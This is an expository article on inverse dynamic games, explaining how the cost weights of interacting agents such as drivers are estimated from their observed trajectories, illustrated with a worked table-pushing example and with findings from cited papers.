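# Estimating Other Agents' Cost Weights from Their Observed Trajectories

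## The problem: reading objectives from movement

Inverse game theory infers the objectives of several interacting agents from a record of their movements. Robots that share a road or a workspace need this because they have to predict how others will react, and those reactions depend on unstated goals. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) uses highway driving as its main case. One car is behind slower traffic and can keep its speed only by changing lanes, but a faster car is approaching in the lane it needs. If the first car pulls out, the second has to brake. Whether the second driver will accept this depends on how much they care about speed compared with distance to other cars. A planner in the first car would have to estimate those preferences as numbers from a short record of the other car's positions.

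Sometimes the observed trajectory is very short. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot at an intersection that has a split second to judge whether another driver will go straight or turn left.

### States, actions and costs

A dynamic game is a model in which several agents (the players) act over time on a shared state, each minimizing its own cost. The state x(t) holds everything about the scene at time t that matters for what happens next. For cars that usually means all positions and velocities. Player i chooses an action ui(t), such as an acceleration and a turning rate, and the dynamics f, which the observer is assumed to know, turn the current state and everyone's actions into the next state:

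x(t+1) = f(x(t), u1(t), …, uN(t))

Each player's cost is a sum over time of known functions, the cost features φ, multiplied by numbers, the cost weights w:

Ji = Σt [ wi1 φ1(x(t), u(t)) + … + wiK φK(x(t), u(t)) ]

A feature in one agent's cost may depend on another agent's part of the state. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) gives a highway example in which the first car's objective is to guide the second into a particular lane. The first car's cost is eight times the second car's squared distance from that lane, plus its own control effort. The second car's cost penalizes its sideways gap to the first car and its deviation from a target speed, with a weight of 4 on each.

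A game small enough to solve by hand has two players, one number as its state and a single step. Picture two people pushing a heavy table back to a mark on the floor. The table starts at x1 = 1, the players push by u1 and u2, and it ends at

x2 = x1 + u1 + u2

Player i's cost is (qi x2² + ri ui²)/2, where qi is the weight on leaving the table away from the mark and ri is the weight on effort. Both players put equal weight on the mark (q1 = q2 = 1), but the second puts twice as much weight on effort as the first (r1 = 1, r2 = 2). Subscripts on x denote time, and those on u, q and r denote players.

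### Two kinds of equilibrium

"Optimal" is simple to define for one agent but not for several, because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium depends on how a strategy is defined.

In an open-loop equilibrium each player commits at the start to a whole sequence of actions. Write ui for player i's sequence and u−i for everyone else's. The starred sequences form an open-loop Nash equilibrium if

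Ji(ui\*, u−i\*) ≤ Ji(ui, u−i\*) for every player i and every alternative sequence ui.

In a feedback equilibrium each player commits to a rule γi instead, and acts on the current state: ui(t) = γi(x(t), t). The condition becomes

Ji(γi\*, γ−i\* | x, t) ≤ Ji(γi, γ−i\* | x, t) for every player i, rule γi, state x and time t,

where the bar means that the cost counts from time t onward, starting in state x. The words "every state and time" carry the extra demand. As Inga Charaja (2020), in *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, explains, feedback rules must still be in equilibrium after a disturbance has knocked the game off its expected path. Open-loop plans need not be.

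A second example from Li and colleagues shows how much this distinction can matter. Two agents move in a plane. The first wants the second to end up at the origin and also wants to minimize its own effort, while the second wants to catch the first. Under the open-loop definition, the first agent takes the second's whole sequence of moves as fixed. Moving would take effort without changing where the second agent goes, so the first stands still. Under the feedback definition, the second agent's rule is to follow, so the first can lure it by moving. The two definitions therefore produce quite different trajectories from identical costs.

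In the table-pushing game the distinction disappears. There is only one step, so nobody gets a later state to react to.

### One player's optimality conditions

Hold the other players' sequences fixed, and player i in an open-loop equilibrium faces an ordinary minimization with the dynamics as a constraint. Attach a multiplier λi(t), the costate, to the part of the constraint that produces x(t). Write gi for player i's cost at a single time step. The first-order conditions, often called KKT conditions after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, are then

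λi(t) = ∂gi/∂x(t) + (∂f/∂x(t))ᵀ λi(t+1)

0 = ∂gi/∂ui(t) + (∂f/∂ui(t))ᵀ λi(t+1)

together with the dynamics themselves, and with λi equal to zero after the final time.

The costate measures how much player i's remaining cost would rise if the state increased by one small unit at time t while all the planned actions stayed the same. The first equation computes the costate backward from the final time, adding the effect of a state change on the current cost to its effect on later costs through the next state. The second equation balances the marginal cost of an action against the marginal value of its effect on the next state. All players share the same dynamics, but each has its own costate because the same change in the state can lower one player's cost and raise another's.

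These equations are necessary conditions, and they generally identify local equilibria. Peters and colleagues accept local equilibria because Nash equilibria are very hard to find in general. Feedback equilibria need additional terms in the first equation, because a change in the state then also changes what the other players do.

For the table, the final state costs player i qi x2²/2, so the first equation gives λi = qi x2. The second gives ri ui + λi = 0. Together,

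ui = −(qi/ri) x2

With the numbers filled in, u1 = −x2 and u2 = −x2/2. Putting both into the dynamics yields x2 = 1 − 1.5 x2, and therefore

x2 = 0.4, u1 = −0.4, u2 = −0.2.

Both costates equal 0.4, so the table's final position has the same marginal cost for each player. The second player pushes half as hard because its cost weight on effort is twice as large. Both costs are convex, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one. If the players minimized the sum of their costs, they would push by 0.5 and 0.25 and leave the table at 0.25, and each would have a lower cost than at the equilibrium. Acting separately, they push less because each counts only its own share of the benefit.

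Computing trajectories from known weights in this way is the forward problem. A robot that plans with a game solves this problem repeatedly as the scene changes. Jain and colleagues point out that each solution gives the robot both a prediction of the other players' trajectories and a plan for its own.

### Why one agent at a time is not enough

Studying each neighbor separately, predicting its path, and then planning around the prediction would be simpler, but the table shows where this approach fails.

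Suppose an observer models the first player as if nobody else were pushing. The observer sees u1 = −0.4 and concludes that the player expected the table to stop at 0.6. Since ui = −(qi/ri) x2, the observer estimates q1/r1 as 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, when the true ratio is 1. Modeling the second player the same way gives a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Both players seem to care less about the mark than they do, because each was counting on the other's help.

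An observer who records both pushes can avoid that mistake by treating the second player's push as given when fitting the first player's weights, which yields the correct ratio. Peters and colleagues show that fitting one agent at a time works more generally if the behavior is an open-loop equilibrium, the costs are linear in the weights, and the observer sees every state and action without noise. The equations then separate, so each player's weights can be found independently.

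Treating the second player's push as fixed gives wrong predictions when the first player's costs change. Suppose the first player's effort weight rises from 1 to 4, and both players know it. A planner that froze the second player's push at −0.2 would have the first player push by 0.16 and expect the table to stop at 0.64. In the new equilibrium, the second player makes up for part of the missing help by pushing about 0.29, over 40 percent more than the frozen prediction, and the table stops at about 0.57. Jain and colleagues remark, in discussing the definition of equilibrium, that a player can't first predict the others and then optimize, because changing its own strategy may change the predictions.

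With feedback strategies, even the fitting step fails. Suppose an observer models the agent that lures its pursuer to the origin, but holds the pursuer's moves fixed. In that model, the agent's effort does nothing to achieve its goal, so no positive weight on effort is compatible with its behavior. To explain the motion, the model must include the pursuer's future reactions.

### The inverse problem and its two aims

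The inverse problem runs the other way, from movement to weights. The observer rarely sees everything. A camera may give noisy positions and no velocities, and another driver's pedal inputs are hidden. Peters and colleagues therefore estimate the weights and the true trajectory together. Given observations y, they solve

maximize p(y | x, u) over w, x and u, subject to (x, u) being an open-loop equilibrium of the game with weights w.

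Here p is a known sensor model that gives the probability of the observations if the true states and actions were x and u. The starting state is also unknown. The equilibrium constraint rules out trajectories that no choice of weights could produce, which helps to fill in what the sensors missed. It also introduces the main assumption, that the agents are in equilibrium with one another, which may not hold for people on a road.

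Molloy, Inga and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, pose the problem in continuous time with fully observed states and actions. Their version reduces to the older problem of inverse optimal control when there is only one player.

People solve inverse games for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Some want to know the weights themselves. Carraro's 1989 study of the "tastes" of European central bankers is an example, and *Inverse Optimal Control and Inverse Noncooperative Dynamic Game Theory* (Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the early inverse games. Others, including most people who build robots, want to know what the agents will do next and care about the weights only because they help predict it.

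Prediction can require less information. Suppose an observer sees only where the table starts and stops. The forward solution gives x2 = x1/(1 + q1/r1 + q2/r2), so the observer learns that the two ratios add up to 1.5, but not the value of each. The sum is enough to predict the final position from any other starting point. For example, a table that starts at 3 will stop at 1.2. But the observer can't tell which player cares more, and the sum is no longer enough for prediction once the game changes. If the first player's effort weight quadruples, a table that starts at 1 will stop at 0.57, given the true original ratios of 1 and 0.5. The swapped ratios of 0.5 and 1 fit the original observation equally well, but they predict 0.47.

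In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) build a method for prediction in matrix games, where each player has a finite list of actions and no state evolves. They look for a distribution over joint actions that would leave the players with no more regret than the observed behavior does, where regret is what a player could have gained by acting differently. They require this for every possible set of weights, so the method can predict behavior without identifying the true weights. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least committed one.

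The method also extends to games that nobody has observed yet, provided the features are the same. This requires the further assumption that preferences which made the players' behavior reasonable in the old game also make it reasonable in the new one. How much is lost in the transfer is still an open question, which *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) studies for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For a planner, new games are probably the most important case, since the next car it encounters will be in a different gap on a different road.

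### From Kalman's question to games

The field began in 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked under what conditions a linear control system is optimal. Given a rule that turns the state into an action, he looked for all the cost functions that the rule minimizes. He considered only linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs, and even there, one rule was often optimal for several different costs.

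Over the next two decades, as Inga Charaja recounts, others extended his results to more general systems and derived formulas for the costs behind a known control law. From the late 1980s, control engineers used the idea mainly for design. A control law that is optimal for some cost, no matter which, has useful stability properties, so they looked for such laws. In 2004, Nori and Frezza applied the idea to data, looking for a cost that explains measured trajectories. Computer scientists had already been working on much the same problem. Russell, and then Ng and Russell in 2000, introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behavior, mostly in settings with finitely many states and actions. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues added the principle of maximum entropy, which Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell later extended to games.

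A few early works also studied inverse games. Fujii and Khargonekar in 1988 and Carraro in 1989 assumed linear dynamics and quadratic costs and, like Kalman, started from the players' feedback rules, known or estimated beforehand. Economists later fit games to data, mostly with simple dynamics and a finite number of states or actions.

The version for continuous motion took shape around 2017, when two groups presented similar papers at the same control conference and then began working together. One group, working with Boeing in Australia, had started by asking how the maneuvers of birds might guide the design of autonomous aircraft. The other, in Karlsruhe, wanted to identify how a human driver behaves when sharing control with a machine. In the preface to their book, Molloy and colleagues say that the leading control journals had published almost nothing on such data-driven inverse problems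 before 2018, for one agent or for several.

Later work addresses more of what robots face in practice, such as missing measurements, feedback strategies and camera images. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) estimates the random disturbances in the dynamics along with the players' costs, and describes extending such stochastic methods to several players as largely unexplored.

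## Choosing the features, the normalization and the type of equilibrium

Before fitting any cost weights, an observer has to choose the features, fix the scale of the weights and decide what kind of equilibrium the players are in. The fitting step takes these choices as given. If one of them is wrong, the fitted model can still match a recording perfectly while giving wrong weights and wrong predictions.

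### What each feature assumes

Peters and colleagues give each car in their two-player traffic experiments five features:

- the squared distance to its goal, counted only in the last few time steps
- minus the logarithm of the squared distance to each other car
- squared speed
- squared turn rate
- squared acceleration

All five weights are positive, so the modeled driver wants to arrive, to keep away from others, to avoid high speeds, and to steer and accelerate gently.

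A feature's exact formula also affects which behavior its weight can account for. The logarithmic penalty on closeness falls ten times as fast at 2 meters as at 20, but it keeps falling at every distance. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that falls to zero beyond a safety distance. If a driver keeps a gap much wider than that distance, the logarithmic penalty can explain the gap as caution, but the other penalty can't.

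A feature may also contain an unknown number. On a highway, drivers have a preferred speed v\* rather than a goal point, and the natural feature is (v − v\*)². Expanding the square gives v² − 2v\*v plus a constant, so an observer can use v² and v as two features, fit a weight for each, and compute the preferred speed from the ratio of the weights. This keeps the cost linear in the unknowns, which makes fitting much easier. No similar rewriting works for an unknown safety distance.

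A wrong feature can distort the estimated weights, as the table-pushing game shows. Suppose the observer thinks the mark is at 0.2 when it is really at 0. The optimality condition becomes ui = −(qi/ri)(x2 − 0.2), and the observed pushes of 0.4 and 0.2 give ratios of 2 and 1, twice the true values. This model reproduces the recording exactly, but if the table starts at 3, it predicts that the table will stop at 0.9, when it will really stop at 1.2. Leaving out a feature can also distort the remaining weights.

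### Fixing the scale

Multiplying all of one player's weights by the same positive number has no effect on behavior. Every trajectory becomes, say, ten times as costly for that player, so the cheapest one is still the cheapest. Each player has a separate free scale, because each minimizes only its own cost. (Models of noisy players are an exception, since a larger scale there usually means more consistent choices.)

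The scales would matter if the players minimized the sum of their costs. Multiplying the first player's cost by ten would then move the table's final position from 0.25 to about 0.13. A planner that minimizes everyone's total cost therefore can't get the weights it needs from equilibrium behavior alone. That behavior shows how each player trades one feature against another, but not whether one player minds a near miss more than another.

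The observer has to fix the scale by convention to get definite numbers. Li and colleagues set each player's weight on effort to 1, which gives q1 = 1 and q2 = 0.5 in the table game. The alternative is to make each player's weights sum to 1, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for the first player and (1/3, 2/3) for the second. Both conventions lead to the same predictions here, but they rule out different weights.

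Fixing a weight at 1 fails if its true value is zero. In the highway example from Li and colleagues, the first car's cost includes a candidate feature for its own lane position, whose true weight is zero. An observer who fixed that weight at 1 could never recover the true costs. The weight on effort is usually safer to fix, because something has to limit how hard a player acts. Making the weights sum to 1 allows any single weight to be zero, but it requires that none be negative. Weights of 1 and −1, for example, add up to zero, so no rescaling can make them sum to 1.

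Each player's weights have to sum to 1 separately. In their running example, Peters and colleagues make the weights of all players together sum to 1, which removes only one of the free scales. In the table game, (q1, r1, q2, r2) could then be (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) or (0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.2), since both sum to 1 and produce the same pushes. This doesn't affect the errors they report. They measure error as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors, averaged over players, and this angle doesn't depend on each player's scale. It depends on the units of the features, though, so errors from studies with different features are hard to compare.

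Normalization removes only the ambiguity in the weights' scale. Li and colleagues give an example in which weights that aren't multiples of each other produce identical behavior.

### Weights that explain everything

Without normalization, setting all the weights to zero is a trivial solution. The table game's optimality condition is ri ui + qi x2 = 0, which holds for every possible push if qi and ri are both zero, since the player is then indifferent between all actions. An algorithm that searches for the weights with the smallest residual can therefore return zeros and fit any recording perfectly, even random motion.

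Peters and colleagues point out that any weights that give a player the same cost for every trajectory the dynamics allow will "explain" all of those trajectories. These weights need not be zero. Suppose an observer adds the squared starting position x1² as a feature. No action can change it, so a player who puts a weight of 1 on this feature and 0 on everything else is again content with any action, even though the weights sum to 1. For this reason, Peters and colleagues also require every weight to exceed a small positive number. The model can then only approximate a player who doesn't care about some feature.

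Weights can also cause problems when they aren't fully degenerate. Peters and colleagues ran a method that minimizes the residual on 880 noisy recordings of two cars. In 104 cases, the estimated weights defined a game so ill-conditioned that their solver couldn't compute an equilibrium. When they hid the cars' speeds, the number rose to 218. They note that this can happen when the cost of proximity dominates the cost of effort.

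### Open-loop or feedback

The equilibrium type affects how the observer interprets each action, because only in a feedback equilibrium does a player count on the others' reactions.

To see the effect on the weights, let the two players push the table twice, with the same weights as before and a cost for its distance from the mark after each push. The equilibria now differ:

| | First pushes | Position after first push | Second pushes | Final position |
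|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0.452 and 0.226 | 0.323 | 0.129 and 0.065 | 0.129 |
| Feedback | 0.449 and 0.211 | 0.340 | 0.136 and 0.068 | 0.136 |

With feedback, both players push less at first. Each knows that if the table is still far from the mark, the other will push harder next time, so leaving it there is less costly.

An observer who sees the feedback pushes but assumes open-loop play will conclude that the agents care less about the mark than they do. The first pushes imply ratios q/r of 0.94 and 0.44, instead of 1 and 0.5. The second pushes give the correct ratios, because no later pushes remain in which anyone could react. In a perfect recording, the observer could detect the mistake from this contradiction, but a little measurement noise could easily hide it.

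The error can be far larger when one agent tries to influence another, as when an agent lures its pursuer to the origin. Li and colleagues found that the two types of equilibrium also differ when that agent wants its pursuer's two coordinates to be equal. In a third variant, both agents want to catch each other, but the first sees the second at twice its true distance from the origin. Only the feedback trajectory was robust to this misperception.

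In Li and colleagues' highway example, the first car guides the second into a lane, and assuming the wrong type of equilibrium can produce wrong weights. If an observer assumes open-loop play and so takes the second car's path as fixed, the recording contains no information about the first car's largest weight, the one on the second car's distance from the lane. The only feature left to explain the first car's steering is its own lane position, whose true weight is zero. In simulated tests on this example, Li and colleagues found that their feedback method predicted trajectories better than an open-loop method, including from new starting points. They generated all the recordings from feedback play, so the tests measure the error from wrongly assuming open-loop play, but not the error from wrongly assuming feedback play.

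The choice between open-loop and feedback equilibria matters less in some games. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) notes that in two-player, zero-sum linear-quadratic games, both types produce the same trajectory if each equilibrium is unique. Traffic isn't zero-sum, since both drivers lose in a crash. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the gap between the two types for linear-quadratic games in which each agent controls only its own part of the state. The bound depends on how strongly each agent's cost depends on the other agents' states, so open-loop play is a better approximation for cars that barely interact than for cars negotiating a merge.

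Open-loop play is plausible when agents can't see one another, or when they don't think about what they will learn later. Feedback play requires agents to observe the state at every step, as drivers who can see each other roughly do. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats the two as extremes, with other patterns of information in between.

Many researchers choose open-loop models simply because they are easier to compute. Peters and colleagues point out that these models can still capture interaction if the agents keep replanning from the latest state. But Chiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which open-loop and feedback trajectories differed greatly even with replanning. For close interactions between people who can see each other, feedback is probably the better assumption if the observer has enough computing power.

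### Constraints that look like preferences

People also act under limits, such as the power of an engine or the edge of a road. A limit adds another multiplier to the optimality conditions. Suppose the first player can't push harder than 0.3. The condition for that player becomes

r1 u1 + q1 x2 − μ = 0,

where μ is positive if the limit holds the player back and zero otherwise. In the new equilibrium, the first player pushes by 0.3, the second by about 0.23, and the table stops at about 0.47.

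An observer who doesn't know about the limit will estimate q1/r1 as 0.3/0.47, or about 0.64, and underestimate how much the first player cares about the mark. For a table that starts at 3, this model predicts a push of 0.9, three times the player's limit. An observer who knows about the limit avoids this prediction but still can't determine the ratio. Every value from 0.64 upward fits, each with its own μ, because when the player is at the limit, the observed push doesn't show how much harder they would have liked to push.

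Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that they know either the costs or the constraints. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) explains that one line of work infers costs from known constraints and the other infers constraints from known costs. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) takes the second approach for several agents, recovering constraints such as the minimum distance between robots. If the observed behavior is consistent with several possible constraints, the method accepts a plan as safe only if it satisfies all of them.

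The cost and the constraints can sometimes be estimated together. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) does this for one agent at a time, using recordings of three people who moved one end of an object while a robot kept changing its position. A quadratic cost with limits on shoulder movement predicted their arm movements well.

A common shortcut is to turn the constraint into a cost. Armstrong and colleagues do this with collision avoidance in their crosswalk experiment, because a separate multiplier for every pair of agents would make the number of unknowns grow with the square of the number of agents. But Zhang and colleagues found that methods which represent constraints as logarithmic costs, much like the proximity feature above, couldn't recover enough information about the constraints to plan safe motions.

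### How far ahead each agent looks

The costs so far count every moment equally. Armstrong and colleagues instead give each agent a discount factor δi and multiply its cost at time t by δi to the power t. At δi = 1, all moments count equally. A smaller value describes a short-sighted agent, such as a driver who brakes late for an intersection.

Estimating a discount factor δi adds only one unknown per agent, but it can be hard to separate from the weights. In the one-push table game, effort comes at time 1 and the final position counts at time 2, so the condition becomes ui = −δi(qi/ri)x2. A player with δi = 1 and qi/ri = 1 therefore pushes as hard as one with δi = 0.5 and qi/ri = 2. With two pushes and open-loop play, the observer can tell these players apart by working out the product δi(qi/ri) from the last push and then δi from the first.

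To estimate all the unknowns at once, Armstrong and colleagues start from a guess and compute the open-loop equilibrium. They then differentiate the optimality conditions to find how the predicted trajectory would shift with each unknown, adjust the guess to bring the prediction closer to the observations, and repeat. On average, their method reduced trajectory error by more than 33 percent compared with an otherwise identical method that fixes every discount factor at 1.

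The evidence for real people is thinner than that figure suggests. One of the two comparisons used simulated delivery robots that really were short-sighted. The other used a drone recording of two pedestrians and two cars at an intersection in Aachen, a single interaction of about six and a half seconds, with different amounts of artificial noise added. Any model with an extra free parameter per agent should also do somewhat better. Some error remained even without added noise, and they attribute it partly to assuming open-loop play.

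They also found that the discount factors were sometimes nearly impossible to estimate. In the robot experiment, the equilibrium was almost the same for any discount factors above about 0.5, as long as the two robots' factors were similar. They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the estimates toward 1, so in such cases the estimates depend partly on the observer's prior belief that agents are far-sighted.

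### Weights that change with the scene

A driver may tolerate small gaps on a crowded ramp but not on an empty road. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) let the weights depend on the scene. A neural network takes the last second of every agent's movement, and a map if available, and outputs each agent's weights on four features: distance to the goal, proximity, crossing the lane boundary and effort. They trained it on 500 example trajectories.

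Liu and colleagues tested the network's contribution by replacing it with a method that fits the weights directly by gradient descent, leaving the rest of their system unchanged. With two agents, the network didn't help. The average position error was 0.13 with it and 0.12 without it. With four agents, the network reduced the error from 5.32 to 3.21, and with five cars merging on a highway, from 13.37 to 11.03. These position errors are a better guide than the weight errors. The paper reports weight errors as high as 3.82 for the full system, but the formula it gives can't exceed 1 when all weights are positive.

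The example trajectories came from simulation, which leaves open whether the network would learn how real drivers' priorities change. The observer also has to train the network beforehand instead of fitting four numbers per agent during the interaction, and a standard recurrent layer of the size used has about fifty thousand parameters. If the training examples don't resemble the current scene, the cost weights may be wrong from the start.

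Letting the weights change can also hide other mistakes. In the two-push game, the contradiction between the first and second pushes was the only sign that the observer had assumed the wrong type of equilibrium. An observer who lets the weights change between pushes will instead conclude that both players started to care more about the mark.

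## Fitting weights to complete recordings

An observer who has recorded every state and action can estimate the weights without computing an equilibrium. The optimality conditions hold along any open-loop equilibrium, as long as no constraint is binding. The observer can therefore substitute the recorded states and actions into these conditions and look for the weights that minimize the violation, which is called the residual.

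Peters and colleagues trace this approach in games to two papers. In 2017, Rothfuß and colleagues minimized the residual of the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium. In 2020, Awasthi and Lamperski extended the method to games with limits on states and actions. Both papers built on residual methods for a single agent.

### From optimality conditions to least squares

With each player's cost written as a weighted sum of features, the optimality conditions become

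λi(t) − (∂f/∂x(t))ᵀ λi(t+1) − Σk wik ∂φk/∂x(t) = 0

(∂f/∂ui(t))ᵀ λi(t+1) + Σk wik ∂φk/∂ui(t) = 0

These equations are hard to solve in the forward problem because the states and actions are unknown and usually enter nonlinearly. Here the observer knows the states and actions, so every derivative can be evaluated to a number, even if the dynamics are those of a car and one feature is the logarithm of a distance. Only the weights and costates remain unknown, and the equations are linear in them.

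Stack player i's weights and costates into one long vector zi. The conditions for the whole recording then read Mi zi = 0, where the matrix Mi contains only recorded or computed numbers, and the estimate is the solution of

minimize ‖Mi zi‖² over zi, with one weight fixed at 1.

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. It is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum, and it stays convex if the observer also requires the weights to be positive.

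Adding a costate for every time step doesn't leave too many unknowns, because the first equation supplies exactly as many conditions as there are costates. The second equation adds one condition per action variable at each time step, and these extra conditions determine the weights. A car with two action variables, recorded for 20 steps, yields 40 extra conditions for perhaps five weights, although some of these conditions may be redundant.

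The observer can fit each player separately because the other players' actions appear in Mi only as recorded numbers, and their weights and costates don't appear in it. *Forward and Inverse Methods in Optimal Control and Dynamic Game Theory* (Awasthi, 2019) shows that this separation also holds when the game has constraints.

Molloy and colleagues develop two versions of the method. The first penalizes violations of both equations. The second computes the costates backward from the final time, so the costate equation holds exactly and only the weights are left to fit. It also lets the observer choose which time steps to use in the action equation, and so leave out those when a player was at a limit.

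The table game shows why that matters. Let the two players push twice, with open-loop play and the usual weights, but suppose the first player can't push harder than 0.3. The limit binds only on the first push. The first player pushes by 0.3 and then by 0.165, and the table stops at 0.412 and then at 0.165. Fitting both pushes as if there were no limit gives q1/r1 = 0.56. Fitting only the second gives the correct ratio, 0.165/0.165 = 1.

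Molloy and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated game adapted from a model of how birds avoid each other in flight, with 12 state variables and seven features per player. The first version recovered the weights to within 0.05 percent and the second to within 0.17 percent, using as few as three time steps. The recordings were perfect and were generated from the assumed features. Molloy and colleagues list noise and wrong features as open problems.

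### A reading error in the table game

With one push and r1 fixed at 1, the first player's squared residual is

(λ1 − q1 x2)² + (u1 + λ1)².

The recorded values are u1 = −0.4 and x2 = 0.4. Both terms are zero at λ1 = 0.4 and q1 = 1. In general, the residual is zero when qi/ri = −ui/x2, so the estimates are q1/r1 = 1 and q2/r2 = 0.5, which are the true ratios.

Now suppose the observer misreads the final position as 0.5. The first ratio falls to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the second to 0.4, so both players again seem to care less about the mark than they actually do. The residual is still exactly zero, because eliminating the costate leaves one equation for each player's one unknown ratio.

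The observer can detect the problem by solving the forward game with the new ratios. In that solution, the table stops at 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.45, and the players push by 0.36 and 0.18. These numbers match neither the true trajectory nor the misread one. The trajectory error is the gap between a recorded trajectory and the equilibrium trajectory for the estimated weights. Here it is clearly above zero, even though the residual is zero.

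The two measures disagree because the misread data violate the dynamics. A table that starts at 1 and moves by 0.4 and 0.2 must stop at 0.4. The residual method uses the derivatives of the dynamics but never checks whether the recorded states follow from the recorded actions. The observer could check this by hand in such a small game, but a long recording with noise in every number has small inconsistencies throughout, and they can ruin the estimate.

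### Feedback play: first the gains, then the costs

The residual method above assumes open-loop play. With feedback play, the extra terms for the other players' reactions depend on strategies that the observer doesn't know. But in a linear-quadratic game, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, each player's equilibrium strategy is linear in the state, so the observer can estimate these strategies directly from the data.

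The dynamics are x(t+1) = A x(t) + Σj Bj uj(t), and player i's strategy is ui(t) = −Ki(t) x(t). The entries of Ki are player i's feedback gains, which determine how strongly the player reacts to each part of the state. The observer can get the gains by regressing recorded actions on recorded states. With everyone's gains, the observer can also compute the matrix F = A − Σj Bj Kj, which maps each state to the next when all players follow their strategies.

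The costs have to satisfy the coupled Riccati equations:

Ri(t) Ki(t) = Biᵀ Pi(t+1) F(t)

Pi(t) = Qi(t) + F(t)ᵀ Pi(t+1) F(t) + Ki(t)ᵀ Ri(t) Ki(t)

Here Qi and Ri are the matrices of cost weights on the state and on player i's own actions. The matrix Pi(t) measures player i's remaining cost from time t onward, and it equals Qi at the final time. In the forward problem, the gains and Pi are both unknown and multiply each other, which couples the players. When the gains are known, the equations are linear in Pi, Qi and Ri, and each player's weights can be found separately.

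The two-push table game with feedback play is small enough to do this by hand. The first player's gain at each push is the push divided by the table's position just before it, which gives 0.449 and then 0.4. After the first push, the table is at a fraction F = 0.340 of its starting distance from the mark, and after the second, it is at 0.4 of the remaining distance.

With r1 = 1, we can work backward from the second push, where 0.4 = q1 × 0.4, so q1 = 1. At the first push, the player also accounts for the cost of the second, which adds 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 to the weight on the table's position. The first Riccati equation gives this total weight as 0.449/0.340 = 1.32, so q1 is again 1.32 − 0.32 = 1. An observer who assumed open-loop play got 0.94 from the same push, so accounting for the later reactions removes the error.

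In *Solution Sets for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Inga, Bischoff and colleagues developed the method for continuous-time games that go on forever. In such games the gains and the matrices Pi are constant, so the observer can estimate one set of gains from the whole recording. If the estimated gains aren't exact, there may be no costs that satisfy the equations exactly, so they minimize the remaining violation with a quadratic program. In a simulated game with three players, they added noise to the recordings. The largest error in any state variable, relative to that variable's peak, was 26 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels and 1.4 percent at 30 decibels.

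Martirosyan and Cao (2023), in *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games*, also start from a regression, but they choose the effort matrices in advance, adjust each Pi by gradient descent until it reproduces the estimated gains, and compute Qi from the Riccati equation. They also give a version for unknown dynamics. They seek only a game with the same feedback strategies as the observed one, which is enough for prediction as long as nobody's costs change.

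### Random disturbances and changing costs

Two papers from 2025 extend the gain-first approach to interactions that end at a fixed time and include Gaussian disturbances. Such disturbances don't change the equilibrium strategies of a linear-quadratic game if the players see the state exactly, so the observer can use the same Riccati equations. But the gains now change over time, so the observer needs several recordings of the same game and has to run a separate regression across them at each moment.

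Disturbances help a regression separate the gains on different parts of the state. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* reports a simulation in which all 20 recordings started from the same state. Without disturbances, they would have been 20 copies of one trajectory, and no regression could have separated the gains.

After fitting the gains and the costs, the method estimates the size of the disturbances from the movement that the dynamics and recorded actions don't explain. With only 20 moments from each recording, the average path under the estimated costs deviated from the true one by at most 0.2 percent of its peak, but the error in the state's variance was 11 percent. Using all 500 moments cut the variance error to 1.7 percent but raised the computing time from 1.4 to 17 seconds. Most of this improvement came by 100 moments, and after that only more recordings would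 help much.

The paper proves that the method recovers the costs exactly, up to scale, from perfect recordings that vary enough, and that the estimated size of the disturbances converges to the truth as data accumulate. It gives no error bound for a finite number of recordings. It guarantees unique costs only if every player acts directly on every state variable. Drivers can't do this, because a pedal affects a car's position only by changing its speed.

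*Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2025) does give a bound. Ren and Kamgarpour let every cost weight change between time steps, because a driver thinks mostly about collisions while another car is close and mostly about the destination afterward. Their algorithm works backward through the Riccati equations, as in the table example, but solves for new weights at each step. It also includes linear cost terms, which can represent a target position or a local approximation of a collision cost.

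The bound has two parts. Suppose the observer sees the states exactly and the actions with noise. With a number of recordings that grows like ε⁻² log(1/δ), the estimated strategy at each time step is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in the weights at time t is then at most proportional to ε, with probability at least

(1 − δ)^(T − t + 1),

where T is the final time. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many recordings. The exponent reflects the backward calculation, in which each step inherits the errors of all later ones. With T = 20 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee holds with probability 0.99 for the last weights but only about 0.82 for the first.

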